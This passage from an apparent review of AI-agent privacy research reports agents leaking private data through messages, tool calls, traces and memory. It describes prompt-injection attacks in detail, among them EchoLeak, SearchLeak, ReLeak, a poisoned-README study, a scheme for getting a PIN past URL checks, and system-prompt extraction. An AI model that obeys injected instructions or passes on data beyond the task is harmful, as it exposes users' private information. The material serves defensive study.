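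*Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, can also make a model worse at judging what to share, even when the examples are harmless. One model fine-tuned to be more helpful included details such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that fine-tunes a carefully trained model for its own business may therefore need to repeat the privacy tests, even if its training data contains nothing private.

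## Leaks between agents, in tool calls and from stored memory

Tests of oversharing mostly examine the message that reaches a person. When several agents share a job, much of what they write goes to other agents, to tools or into storage, where the user is unlikely to see it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but sent the patient's complete medical record to a second agent that handled verification.

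Suppose Maya's employer replaces her assistant with a team of agents. A coordinator reads her request to move the meeting with Tom, retrieves the health note and forwards the whole note to a scheduling agent as background. The scheduling agent mentions her epilepsy in its reasoning while working out what it may tell Tom. It then calls a room-booking tool and enters "no flickering lights, attendee has epilepsy" in the "requirements" field. It saves a summary to memory shared with the other agents, and the program running the agents logs every step.

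Tom receives "Could we do Friday at ten?", which reveals nothing. By then the system has made five new copies of the diagnosis, in the message between agents, the reasoning trace, the tool's arguments, the shared memory and the log. The booking company can read one, and the engineers who maintain the system can read others. All five remain even if Maya deletes the original note.

### Clean replies and leaking messages

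El Yagoubi and colleagues measured how often this happens, using 1,000 scenarios they wrote in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gave the agents 29 private fields, of which domain experts judged only three necessary for the task. Five models ran each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The researchers then used pattern searches and a judge model to check the final reply, the messages between agents and the shared memory for unnecessary fields.

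In the two-agent runs, the final reply leaked 27.2% of the time, messages 68.8% and shared memory 46.7%. When a single agent did the whole job, its final reply leaked more often, 43.2% of the time. Messages leaked more often than replies for every model:

| Model | Final reply leaked | Message between agents leaked | Reply clean, but a leak inside the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
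| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |
| All | 27.2% | 68.8% | 41.7% |

The 41.7% is a share of all runs, including those with no leak, although the paper describes it as the share of violations that a check of the final reply would miss. Something leaked in 68.9% of runs, so a check of the final reply would have missed 41.7 / 68.9, or about 61%, of the runs that leaked.

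Half of the scenarios included an attack, such as a poisoned document. The paper partly attributes the high leak rate in messages to these attacks, but in its own results messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. The paper's 79.9% attack success rate counts every leak during an attack, including leaks that would have happened anyway.

Some of these are leaks only if another agent counts as a recipient. If one company runs both agents and nobody reads their messages, an unnecessary diagnosis in a message hasn't yet reached anyone who shouldn't have it. El Yagoubi and colleagues accept this. They distinguish between breaking a data minimisation rule, raising the risk of a breach, and an actual breach, and say their test mainly measures the first. The 68.8% is therefore best read as how often agents passed on data that the task didn't need.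 Such data becomes more dangerous once an attacker controls one of the agents or an outsider gets access to the logs.

Software that filters only the final reply can't stop internal leaks. In a smaller set of attack-free scenarios, such a filter cut the leak rate in replies from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. A privacy instruction cut the rate in replies to 19% and the internal rate only to 29%. The researchers then built a filter that also covered messages and memory, and tested it on 120 scenarios. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed the data the filter removed.

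### Tool arguments, reasoning traces and logs

El Yagoubi and colleagues checked tool arguments and logs in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unnecessary private data to tools in 62% of scenarios with GPT-4o mini, the lowest rate of any model tested, and in 86% with Llama. Outside companies often run these tools, so sending them private data is a more obvious leak than passing it between two agents of the same employer. In over 65% of scenarios, private data appeared in tool arguments or logs but not in the final reply.

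Logs contained private data more often than tool arguments did, because they included the models' reasoning. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and the interface may hide this text from the user. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, private data appeared in tool arguments in 74% of scenarios and in logs in 85%, so in some runs the model used the data in its reasoning but left it out of the tool call.

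*Leaky Thoughts*, by Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025), had already found the same problem in single models. According to El Yagoubi and colleagues' summary, reasoning models frequently put sensitive user data in their traces even when the final answer looks safe, and longer reasoning increases the risk.

This complicates the advice to make an agent think about privacy before it writes. Goel and Gurevych sharply reduced leaks by having the agent consider the recipient first. But a model that works out whether Tom should hear about Maya's epilepsy will probably write "epilepsy" in its trace, even if it leaves it out of the message to Tom. The extra reasoning is worthwhile if the operator discards the trace, but not if the operator stores it with the ordinary logs or passes it to the next agent.

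### How the agents are connected

In the two-agent system, a secret can reach only one other agent. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, also tested larger groups. They ran each of 485 scenarios from El Yagoubi and colleagues in six arrangements. These were the original pair; a star, in which one coordinator directs six workers; a hierarchy of seven agents, including two middle managers; and groups of four, seven and ten in which every agent can message every other agent.

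The share of scenarios with a leak somewhere in the system stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%. The arrangement mainly affected who received the secret. It reached at least one of the added agents in 34% to 39% of scenarios in the star, 43% to 48% in the groups of equals and 50% to 52% in the hierarchy. Ogundoyin and Ikram summarise this as a rise from 0% to 52.2%, but the original pair has no added agents, so its figure could only be 0%. They also treated every added agent as unauthorised, whereas a real company might allow an added agent to see some of the data.

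These results came from Alibaba's Qwen3-32B running on LangGraph, one of several software frameworks that connect agents. On another framework, AutoGen, the groups of equals exposed the secret most often, up to 37.5% of the time, compared with 24.7% for the hierarchy. Adding agents didn't always increase exposure.

The frameworks seem to differ in how they carry information between agents that aren't directly connected. In AutoGen's hierarchy, the secret reached an added agent in 34.0% of runs when the agent holding it was directly connected to an added agent, but in only 2.8% when another agent had to pass it on. LangGraph's rates were 55.9% and 60.3%, so the extra step gave no protection. An AutoGen agent has to repeat the secret in a new message for the next agent to see it, and often doesn't. LangGraph keeps earlier information in a state that later agents can read. Ogundoyin and Ikram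 consider this a plausible explanation but haven't ruled out others, such as differences in scheduling.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. Across the larger arrangements, the secret reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of scenarios with GPT-5 mini and in 9% to 12% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Despite this low average, Gemini forwarded criminal histories in 63.6% of cases and internal notes in 36.4% in the hierarchy, though it almost never forwarded identifiers such as phone or account numbers there.

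In longer scripted conversations, secrets leaked most often when one agent asked another to confirm or restate a particular value. They leaked in 25.9% of these turns, compared with less than 3% of turns of any other kind, including handing over a case and explaining a decision. Developers could reduce this risk by having agents confirm a match without repeating the value, although a "yes" would still reveal it to an agent that had guessed correctly.

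### Cleaning a message for its recipient

A filter that removes every sensitive value also removes those the recipient needs. For example, the scheduling agent may need Maya's phone number, but the agent that orders the coffee doesn't. Ogundoyin and Ikram therefore built RECONS, a filter that looks for sensitive values in a message, checks whether the receiving agent is allowed to have each one, and disguises those it isn't.

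The filter disguises different kinds of values differently. It replaces an account number with another number in the same format, so that software expecting an account number still works, and it replaces a name with a consistent pseudonym. For a fact stated in prose, a model writes a vaguer version and a judge checks that it no longer reveals the fact. A vaguer version can still fail this check. When the model replaced a pending harassment lawsuit with a "pending legal matter", the judge still classed it as a disclosure. After three failed attempts, the filter deletes the passage.

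They compared four approaches on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop the filter:

| Approach | Forbidden values that still got through | Permitted values that got through |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 96.7% | not comparable |
| Presidio, a standard open-source filter | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Removing every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS appears to preserve far more useful information at almost no cost to privacy. But the right-hand column rests on only 303 permitted values, against 34,581 forbidden ones, and all of them come from ten scenarios. (The paper gives 0% for permitted values without a filter, which can't mean the same thing as the other figures, because nothing was removing them.)

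A further comparison suggests that checking the recipient made little difference. Ogundoyin and Ikram replaced the recipient check with a fixed list of fields that any agent could receive. Forbidden values got through 29.81% of the time, about half a percentage point more than with the recipient check, and all of the permitted values got through. In this test, most of the advantage over blanket removal came from having a list of permitted fields. Recipient checks would probably matter more in a system where agents have many different permissions, but these scenarios contain too few permitted values to show it.

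RECONS's main weakness was in finding the secrets, since it had never detected 95.5% of the forbidden values that got past it. It missed facts that depend on context, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, much more often than names and numbers, and 55.7% of these context-dependent facts got through. It also can't check the recipient of a tool call, because the record of the call doesn't show which agent will eventually use the result.

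### Negotiating with an outside agent

An assistant that books a holiday or buys insurance may have to deal with an agent working for the seller. That agent is plainly an outsider, but the assistant has to share some information with it so that the seller can make an offer. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulated such negotiations in travel, property and insurance. The assistants had access to the emails, bank records, medical histories and calendars of 12 fictional users.

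The seller's agent did its normal job but also tried to get one private item, always with a plausible reason. An estate agent, for instance, asked for details of a couple's retirement plans to find a home suited to an active life. The requests typically came after two or three turns, once the agents had made some progress, and often used official-sounding phrases such as "standard protocol".

The researchers wrote 611 such attempts. Some targeted information unrelated to the purchase, such as a relative's employer. Others targeted related information that the seller didn't need, or details that the assistant should have shared only in a general form. For example, if a buyer's parents visit every month from Vancouver, the assistant may say that the buyer needs a guest room.

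All seven models took part in the travel negotiations, where the attempts succeeded 27.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 88.5% of the time against GPT-5. The paper's summary gives a range of 37% to 88%, but the lower figure covers all three domains and the higher one covers only travel. GPT-5 was also the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged instead, the success rate against GPT-5 was 81.6%, still the highest.

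Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more, but leak rates varied widely among the useful assistants. The weakest assistants leaked relatively little, and Claude Haiku 3.5 completed only 65% of the required parts of its travel plans. Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and GPT-5 all completed at least 95% of theirs, yet Sonnet 4 leaked in 56% of attempts, Grok 3 in 68% and GPT-5 in 89%. An assistant could evidently give a seller's agent what it needed while leaking much less than GPT-5 did.

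The assistants had most trouble with information that was partly relevant. In the insurance negotiations, Claude Sonnet 4 revealed exact details in 94% of cases that called for a general version, and leaked unrelated information in 58% of cases. It leaked health information in 96% of attempts by insurers and 50% of attempts by estate agents. The model seems to respond to the setting, but it treats the details as shareable if the subject is relevant. GPT-5 made a similar mistake in Mireshghallah and colleagues' tests.

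Instructing Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced its rate from 67% to 44%. The improvement was smaller than similar instructions achieved in some tests of ordinary tasks, perhaps because the seller's agent could keep giving reasons why the information was necessary.

### Harmless answers that identify someone together

Several agents can together reveal a secret that none of them states. Suppose Tom has heard that one of the company's 256 employees has epilepsy. He asks the human resources agent about flexible working, and it tells him that one of the eight people in sales, whom it doesn't name, takes Thursdays off for neurological treatment. He then asks the calendar agent which salespeople are away on Thursdays, and it replies that only Maya is. The second answer contains nothing about health, but combined with the first it suggests that Maya is the employee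 with epilepsy.

Before he asks, Tom's uncertainty about who has epilepsy is log₂ 256 = 8 bits. If he takes the person in treatment to be the one he heard about, the first answer leaves eight candidates, so he gains 5 bits. The second answer gives him the other 3. With S for the person's identity and A and B for the two answers, the total is

I(S; A, B) = I(S; A) + I(S; B | A)

The last term is what B reveals to someone who already knows A. A filter that inspects only the calendar agent's answer in effect estimates I(S; B), which is close to zero because people take Thursdays off for many reasons. To detect the leak, the filter would also need to account for what the other agent had already told Tom. The company could keep a shared record of who has learned what, but that record would itself be very sensitive.

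According to Ogundoyin and Ikram, *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) found that prompting agents to reason step by step blocked only 31% to 39% of such reconstructions.

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tested whether a judge could reconstruct a secret in their own scenarios from hints in one channel, from two channels together, or from the combined knowledge of two agents. In 179,098 checks, the judge flagged 550 cases, and manual review rejected every one. Most contained no evidence of the true value, and in others a single agent already had it.

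The two results are compatible. Many of the secrets in Ogundoyin and Ikram's scenarios, such as account numbers and dates of birth, can't be deduced from harmless remarks. And unlike the answers about Maya, the facts in the scenarios weren't designed to fit together. The finding suggests that reconstruction is rare when nobody is attempting it, but it is weak evidence about what happens when a colleague chooses the questions.

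### Getting stored records out by asking

Many agents keep records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones to use as examples. If several people share the agent, one person's request can bring another person's record into the context window. A user can then try to make the agent repeat that record. The MEXTRA attack extracted records this way through ordinary user messages, without direct access to the memory.

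Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared this attack on stored memories with similar attacks on documents and tool content. In each case the attacker has to direct the model to the retrieved material, because a general request for everything in its context often fails. The attacker also has to ask for the material in a form the agent can produce, such as an answer, a list of evidence or a tool argument. Each request retrieves only a few records, so the attacker has to vary the requests to reach others.

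They sent 30 such requests to each system, using five models and repeating everything five times. Two of the systems, one for querying medical records and one for shopping on the web, each had a memory of 200 records. Both repeated every record they had retrieved, for every request and with all five models. The medical agent retrieved four records at a time, so 30 requests could expose at most 120 of its 200 records, and fewer if the same records came up repeatedly. But nothing in the models stopped the attacker from sending more requests.

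Depending on the model, at least one retrieved document leaked in 80% to 98% of attempts, and all of them leaked in 0% to 21%. This store held only five documents and the system retrieved two at a time, so the figures may not apply to a company's archive. When the system retrieved four, one model leaked something in every attempt but repeated all four in less than 6%.

For tool content, the rates ranged from 27% to 100%, depending on the model and where the content could appear. When requests kept the same task but didn't ask for the content, the rates fell to between 0% and 7%, so these leaks were mostly a result of the attack. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' study, by contrast, agents passed on unnecessary data in their messages without being asked to.

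People who read a sample of 200 outputs found useful private information in 100 of them. An exact search for the stored items had missed 12 of those 100 because the model had reworded or condensed the material.

### Deleting a fact

A user can ask an agent to forget a stored fact. *MEMLEAK* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether this works. Systems that deleted the text entry revealed the fact in response to less than 1% of direct questions. One system kept the whole conversation and told the model not to use the fact, and it revealed the fact 17% of the time.

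Deletion was less effective when the agent also stored pictures. One fictional user asked an agent to forget a preference for diving in warm tropical waters. The system removed the entry and every image attached to it. Seven images attached to other facts remained, including pictures of a diving watch, a coral reef and a tropical coast. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4 what it could infer about the user's preferences, it described someone who liked tropical waters and probably snorkelled and dived.

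Wang and Zhang repeated this with 300 deleted facts about 38 fictional people, and three judge models decided by majority whether each answer revealed the fact:

| Material available to the model | Deleted facts recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| Images from other people's profiles | 0.3% |
| The deleted fact's own images, if the system failed to remove them | 48.7% |
| The same person's images about other facts | 12.0% |
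| The same person's text entries about other facts | 18.3% |

The first two rows show that the model wasn't just guessing. The result for images also held with GPT-4o (9.3%) and with real stock photographs in place of generated ones (10.6%), although neither test used anyone's actual photo collection. Text was the larger source of leaks, but 17 of the 36 facts recovered from images could not be recovered from text, so a company that checked only its text entries would miss them.

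Whether this should count as a leak is debatable. Wang and Zhang count it as one when the user has asked the agent to forget the fact, the answer reveals the fact or enough to reconstruct it, and the evidence is data the agent has kept about that user. They exclude general knowledge, such as recognising Paris from any photograph of the Eiffel Tower. In their view, a request to forget applies to the fact itself, so the agent hasn't fulfilled the request if it can still work the fact out. They note that this fits the purpose of the right to erasure in European data protection law, but don't claim to settle what the law requires.

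The deletion was perfect, however, by the standard of differential privacy, which compares a system that holds a record with one that doesn't. Once the diving entry and its images are gone, the system is the same as if the user had never mentioned diving, and the picture of the reef would support the same guess in either case.

Under contextual integrity, it matters who receives the inference. If the agent works out the user's taste in diving and tells only the user, it has broken a promise to forget, but no outsider has learned anything. If it tells a travel company, the user has good reason to call that a leak. Wang and Zhang's test doesn't distinguish these cases. Its percentages measure how often a fact remains recoverable after deletion, whereas a leak in the sense used for Maya's email also requires a recipient.

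The user's intent also matters. Someone who asks an assistant to forget a pregnancy probably wants it to stop acting on the pregnancy, even if it still has evidence of it, but a user who removes an outdated travel preference may be unhappy to lose holiday photographs as a result.

Wang and Zhang tested a remedy in which a model examined the images left after the usual deletion and flagged any that seemed related to the deleted fact. Removing the flagged images cut the rate of recovery from images from 12.0% to 2.0%, but for each forgotten fact it also deleted 21% of the images that would otherwise have stayed. Letting the user choose which flagged images to delete would avoid some unwanted losses. For the 18.3% of facts recoverable from text, Wang and Zhang suggest a similar search for entries that imply the deleted fact, but they did not test one.

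## Data sent out through links and image addresses

Huang and colleagues studied attackers who could send an agent requests and read its replies. An outsider usually can't do either, but one who can get the agent to read their text, for example by emailing its user, may be able to make it send out private data in a web address.

A web address names a site and then a page or file on that site. It can also carry extra text, such as the words someone typed into a search box. When a browser requests the address, it sends the site's server everything that follows the site's name, and servers normally record this in a log. If Maya's assistant writes an address on a stranger's site that ends in "epilepsy", and a program requests it, the stranger can read the word in the log, even if the site has no page at that address. Encrypting the connection doesn't help, because the stranger runs the server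 that decrypts it. Servers commonly accept addresses several thousand characters long, which is enough for a password or a page of text.

When an agent writes private data into a web address, the data leaves only when something requests that address. A link is requested when the user clicks it. An image is usually requested as soon as it appears, because many chat programs show images inside replies and the browser loads them automatically. The user may see only a broken image.

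This kind of theft has four steps. The agent reads hostile instructions, gathers private data and writes an address containing the data, and then a program fetches the address. The attacker doesn't need to see the conversation or have an account at the victim's company.

### Three conditions for theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, sets out three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. (Willison is the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection".) They are:

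- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or images an attacker can influence;
- the ability to communicate with the outside world.

Removing any one of these three conditions prevents the theft. An agent without private data has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only trusted material never receives the attacker's instructions. An agent that can't communicate externally may follow the instructions, but the data stays where it is. These measures protect only against theft by outsiders. An agent can also leak data without reading any hostile text, as the one that sent Nora the whole to-do list did.

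The three conditions are hard to avoid. An email account can meet all of them, since it holds private messages, accepts mail from strangers and can send mail to anyone. Even an assistant that can only chat meets the third condition if its window loads images or shows links the user might click.

Willison lists 14 such attacks between April 2023 and February 2025, on products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and others. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the channel used to send the data out. The products still had access to private data and were still exposed to untrusted content, so an attacker who found another channel could extract data again.

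### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs found they could steal data from it by sending an employee one email. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's safeguards. The vulnerability's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

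The first safeguard was a classifier that looks for prompt injections in incoming material. The researchers worded the email as if its instructions were for the recipient, and never mentioned AI, so the classifier let it through. Such attacks are hard for any classifier to catch because work email is full of instructions to people. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but Willison considers 95% a failing grade in web security. If each email had an independent 5% chance of getting past such a filter, an attacker who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

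The email then had to reach the context window. Copilot retrieves only material that seems relevant to the employee's question, and the attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on common workplace subjects, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each, so that a question about any of these subjects could retrieve part of the email. The search was working normally, but it put an outsider's text next to the company's private files with nothing to separate them.

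The instructions told Copilot to find the most sensitive information in its context and put it in a web address, so the attacker didn't need to know what was there. Ravia calls this a "scope violation" because text from outside the organisation made the model use the organisation's internal data without the user's consent. Copilot is a clear example here of the confusable deputy that David C warns about.

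Copilot's second safeguard was a filter that removed links to outside sites from its replies. It caught links written in the usual way but missed those in another standard format, in which the address appears separately from the words the user sees. It also missed pictures in that format, so the attack could use a picture and work without the user clicking anything.

The third safeguard was the browser's enforcement of a content security policy, a list sent with a web page of the sites from which the browser may load pictures and other content. Copilot's policy had about 30 entries, mostly Microsoft services, so the browser blocked direct requests to the attacker's site. The researchers then searched the permitted services for one that would fetch another address on request. They found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, but it worked only if the victim accepted an invitation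 to the attacker's site. A service in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, worked without an invitation. The browser requested a picture from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the stolen data to the attacker's server when it fetched the picture.

Copilot normally shows which documents it used, which might have alerted the victim. The email simply instructed it not to mention the email.

The researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. The victim still had to ask Copilot a question that retrieved the email, so *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) assumes that the victim uses Copilot at least occasionally. According to the paper's timeline, Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft said that no customers had been affected.

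The earlier cases make it hard to accept Reddy and Gujral's claim that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower, more convincing claim that EchoLeak avoided the limits of earlier attacks, which either required the user to direct the chatbot to a hostile page or let the attacker take only certain data.

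### SearchLeak and ReLeak

A year later, *SearchLeak* (2026), from another security company, Varonis, described a similar attack on Copilot. It began with a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's own site, so the destination gave link filters no grounds to block it. The link's address included untrusted text for the search box, which Copilot followed as instructions instead of only searching for it.

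The instructions made Copilot search the victim's mail and put a message's subject line into an image address. Subject lines sometimes contain one-time security codes, which could let the attacker into the victim's other accounts. Unlike EchoLeak, which took whatever was already in Copilot's context, SearchLeak had Copilot look for what the attacker wanted, and could in principle reach anything the victim was allowed to read.

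Copilot had a safeguard that turned pictures in a reply into harmless text, but only after the reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply as it arrived, so it had already requested the picture by then. The request went to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which was on the list of permitted sites. When someone searches with a picture's address, Bing fetches the picture itself, so it sent the subject line to the attacker, as Teams had done in EchoLeak.

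Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), the official notice for CVE-2026-42824, rates the flaw "critical" but scores it only 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. It lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited, and says customers don't need to take any action. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the modest score to the attack requiring a click. EchoLeak, which required no click, scored 9.3.

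Varonis had already used a link of this kind against the personal version of Copilot, in an attack called Reprompt. Microsoft fixed Reprompt in January 2026, but the technique still worked on the business version, which was supposed to have stronger safeguards. Varonis then found a third attack, CoSnitch, which also tampered with Copilot's persistent memory, as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported in August. Microsoft has fixed CoSnitch too. Memory makes the three conditions harder to check, because an agent could read hostile text in one conversation and act on it in another.

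In December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as zero-click. Each began with an email that the victim didn't need to open, and waited for an ordinary question to bring the email into Copilot's context. They differed in how the data left:

| Attack | How the instructions arrived | What the victim had to do | How the data left |
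|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Picture requested by the browser, relayed by Teams |
| SearchLeak | Link | Click the link | Picture requested by the browser, relayed by Bing |
| ReLeak, pictures | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Picture requested by the browser, relayed by Bing |
| ReLeak, files | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Address in a saved file, fetched by Microsoft's servers |
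| ReLeak, code | Email | Ask Copilot a question | Program that Copilot ran, which contacted the attacker |

In the attack through files, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF document containing an address with private data in it, and Microsoft's servers processed the new file in the background. Antipov (2026), in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, reports that in Cato's tests the data left one to eight minutes after the chat ended, even if nobody opened the document. Closing the window after noticing something odd in the reply would therefore not have stopped the leak.

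The attack through code used Copilot's ability to write and run small programs, such as ones that analyse a spreadsheet. Microsoft promised in its documentation that these programs ran without network access, but the researchers got around the isolation and sent data out directly. A content security policy doesn't stop this attack or the one through files, because the request doesn't come from the user's browser.

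Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Microsoft fixed the one in the code tool on 17 September, the one in generated files on 11 November and the Bing one on 15 November. The last fix came at least 87 days after Cato reported the flaw. A relay through Bing still worked after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

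That seems a fair judgement of the design. Copilot was still following instructions from strangers, and its newer abilities to save files and run code had created more ways for data to leak. We can't tell from this how much data anyone has stolen. Cato knew of no affected customers, and all these cases are demonstrations by companies that sell security products. They are good evidence that such thefts were possible, but we can learn little from them about how often attackers try or succeed. Finding the flaws may also be getting easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers had AI agents write test cases, study Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts.

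### When the agent posts the data itself

An agent that can publish text can leak data without any program fetching an address. Willison gives the example of GitHub's official connector for agents, which met all three conditions by itself because it could read public bug reports, open private projects and propose changes to code. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so an attacker could file one containing hostile instructions. An agent that read it could collect data from the owner's private projects and include it in a proposed change that everyone could see. GitLost and the attacks through comments on code repositories also depend on the agent posting the data itself.

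Controls on images and links don't stop an agent from leaking private data in a GitHub post. A list of permitted sites doesn't help either, because the agent needs GitHub to do its job. The agent makes the post with the same tool it uses for legitimate work, so only the contents of the post differ. The operator can reduce the damage by giving an agent that answers a project's public bug reports access to that project and no private ones.

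Attackers can also hide instructions for a coding agent in a software project's documentation. The project's introductory file normally tells readers which commands to run and which files to change, so an agent setting up the project has good reason to follow it. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) tested the effect of adding hostile steps to such files. In the worst case, agents sent out private data in 85% of attempts. None of the 15 people in the study noticed the hostile steps.

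Fifteen people are too few to show that nobody would notice the instructions. If 18% of people noticed them, a group of 15 would still have about a 5% chance of including none of those people. Even at that rate, 82% of people would miss the instructions, so a quick human look at the documentation isn't a reliable safeguard. The study also tested 18 defences, 12 based on fixed rules and 6 on language models, and none detected the instructions reliably without too many false alarms. EchoLeak's email had exploited the same difficulty by giving instructions that seemed normal for the kind of document they were in.

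### Blocking pictures and limiting sites

Because detecting hostile instructions is unreliable, vendors have mostly tried to stop the data from leaving. The simplest fix is to block the chat program from loading external images. This stops any theft that depends on the user's browser fetching an image automatically, and most text-based assistants are nearly as useful without external images.

Copilot's link filter searched the text of a reply for familiar patterns and missed one. Its later safeguard covered pictures but ran too late. It would be safer to check addresses in the component that displays the reply. That component works out where a picture comes from before requesting it, however the model wrote the address, so it can refuse to send the request. Varonis likewise advises companies to clean the output when they display it. The ReLeak attack through files shows that documents the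 agent creates need the same treatment.

A program that blocks images can still leak data through links that the user clicks. A link may be labeled "project summary" while its address contains a password. The program can remove all outside links, but then an assistant that searches the web can't link to its sources.

The browser enforces a content security policy on every image request, so writing the address in an unusual way doesn't get around it. In both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the policy prevented the researchers from sending data straight to their own server. However, the browser only checks which site it is about to contact, so a permitted site that fetches other addresses can still pass on data contained in the rest of the address.

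Varonis therefore recommends treating every permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by users as a possible exit. That is a lot of work when the list includes a search engine and a file-sharing service, which have many features and keep adding more. Some entries in Copilot's policy also covered every address under a shared domain name. The SharePoint entry permitted the sites of all SharePoint customers, and an attacker can become a customer. A much shorter list, limited to servers that only host the company's own icons and pictures, would leave far less to exploit.

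Many operators also give an agent a list of sites that it may contact with its own tools. This list has the same weakness as the browser's. In addition, if people can post on a permitted site, the agent can publish the data there, and the attacker can read it without a relay.

### Proxies, confirmation and known addresses

Some services fetch pictures through a proxy, a server of their own that requests the picture and passes it to the user's browser. This hides the user's network location from the outside site and lets the service scan the picture for harmful files. But the proxy still has to send the picture's address, including any private data in it, to the outside server. Reddy and Gujral list an image proxy alongside a strict content security policy as a way to block this kind of theft, but a proxy blocks it only if it rejects untrusted addresses. A proxy that fetches every address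 it receives relays the data to the outside server, much as the Teams service did in EchoLeak.

A proxy could help if it fetched pictures before the model had seen any private data. For example, the mail system could save a copy of every picture when an email arrived, and the assistant could show only the saved copies. The sender would have chosen each address before the assistant read anything, so the addresses couldn't contain Maya's diagnosis. The assistant could still show the pictures people sent her, but not pictures at addresses it wrote itself.

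An agent can also ask the user before it opens an address or sends a message. This stops automatic thefts, and it works well when the user can tell what the agent is about to send. Maya would probably refuse if her assistant asked to send the word "epilepsy" to a site she had never heard of. But an address can carry the same word in an encoded form that looks like the long strings of characters in ordinary links. If the prompt shows only the site's name, and the site is Bing, she has no reason to object. People who get many prompts may also start approving them without reading, so confirmation is more useful for rare and serious actions than for every page an agent opens.

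OpenAI has tried to avoid most of these prompts by checking whether the exact address is in an index of public web pages, collected by software with no access to users' conversations. If it is, the agent can open the address automatically. Otherwise, the agent has to find another page or ask the user. An address the model has just written to include Maya's PIN will almost certainly not be in the index, even if it is on a well-known site. The check would therefore have stopped a relay through Bing that a list of permitted sites would have allowed.

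The index must be kept separate from users' conversations. If it included addresses that users had opened, one user's private address could become "known" and later pass the check. Many legitimate addresses, such as links to shared documents or password reset pages, aren't in any public index, so the user has to decide whether to open them. A public page that passes the check can still contain hostile instructions.

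An attacker can still get a little data past the check by publishing the addresses in advance. Suppose the attacker creates 40 public pages, one for each digit in each of the four positions of a PIN, and waits for the index to include them. The attacker then uses hostile text to tell Maya's assistant to open the four pages that match her PIN. None of the addresses contains anything about her, and all of them were public before her assistant ran, but the attacker can work out the PIN from which pages the assistant requested. Each request reveals only one digit, so stealing a PIN takes four requests, but stealing a page of text would take thousands, which an operator could easily notice or limit.

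## Recovering hidden information from harmless replies

The attacks on Copilot needed a web address to carry the stolen data. But an assistant's replies can themselves reveal some of what it refuses to repeat, because every reply depends on the whole context window. Researchers first used this to recover system prompts. They have since recovered numbers and personal facts from replies that never mention them.

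### Asking for the system prompt

Many companies treat their system prompts as secrets, and some people have sold prompts on marketplaces. The oldest way to get a prompt is to ask the model for it. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) tried simple requests on 11 models and found that the models revealed their prompts with high probability. Because a model can also make up a plausible prompt, they built a test that tells real prompts from invented ones with high precision.

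Asking a model for its system prompt still works to some extent. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent question 41 commercial models and adjust its approach to their replies. They report success with all 41, but they could rarely see the real prompt, so they counted an attempt as successful if repeated questioning produced similar answers. Only one model, Grok, gave the actual text. Another 29% gave detailed rules, and 68% gave little more than the model's identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm, which a model could give without any system prompt.

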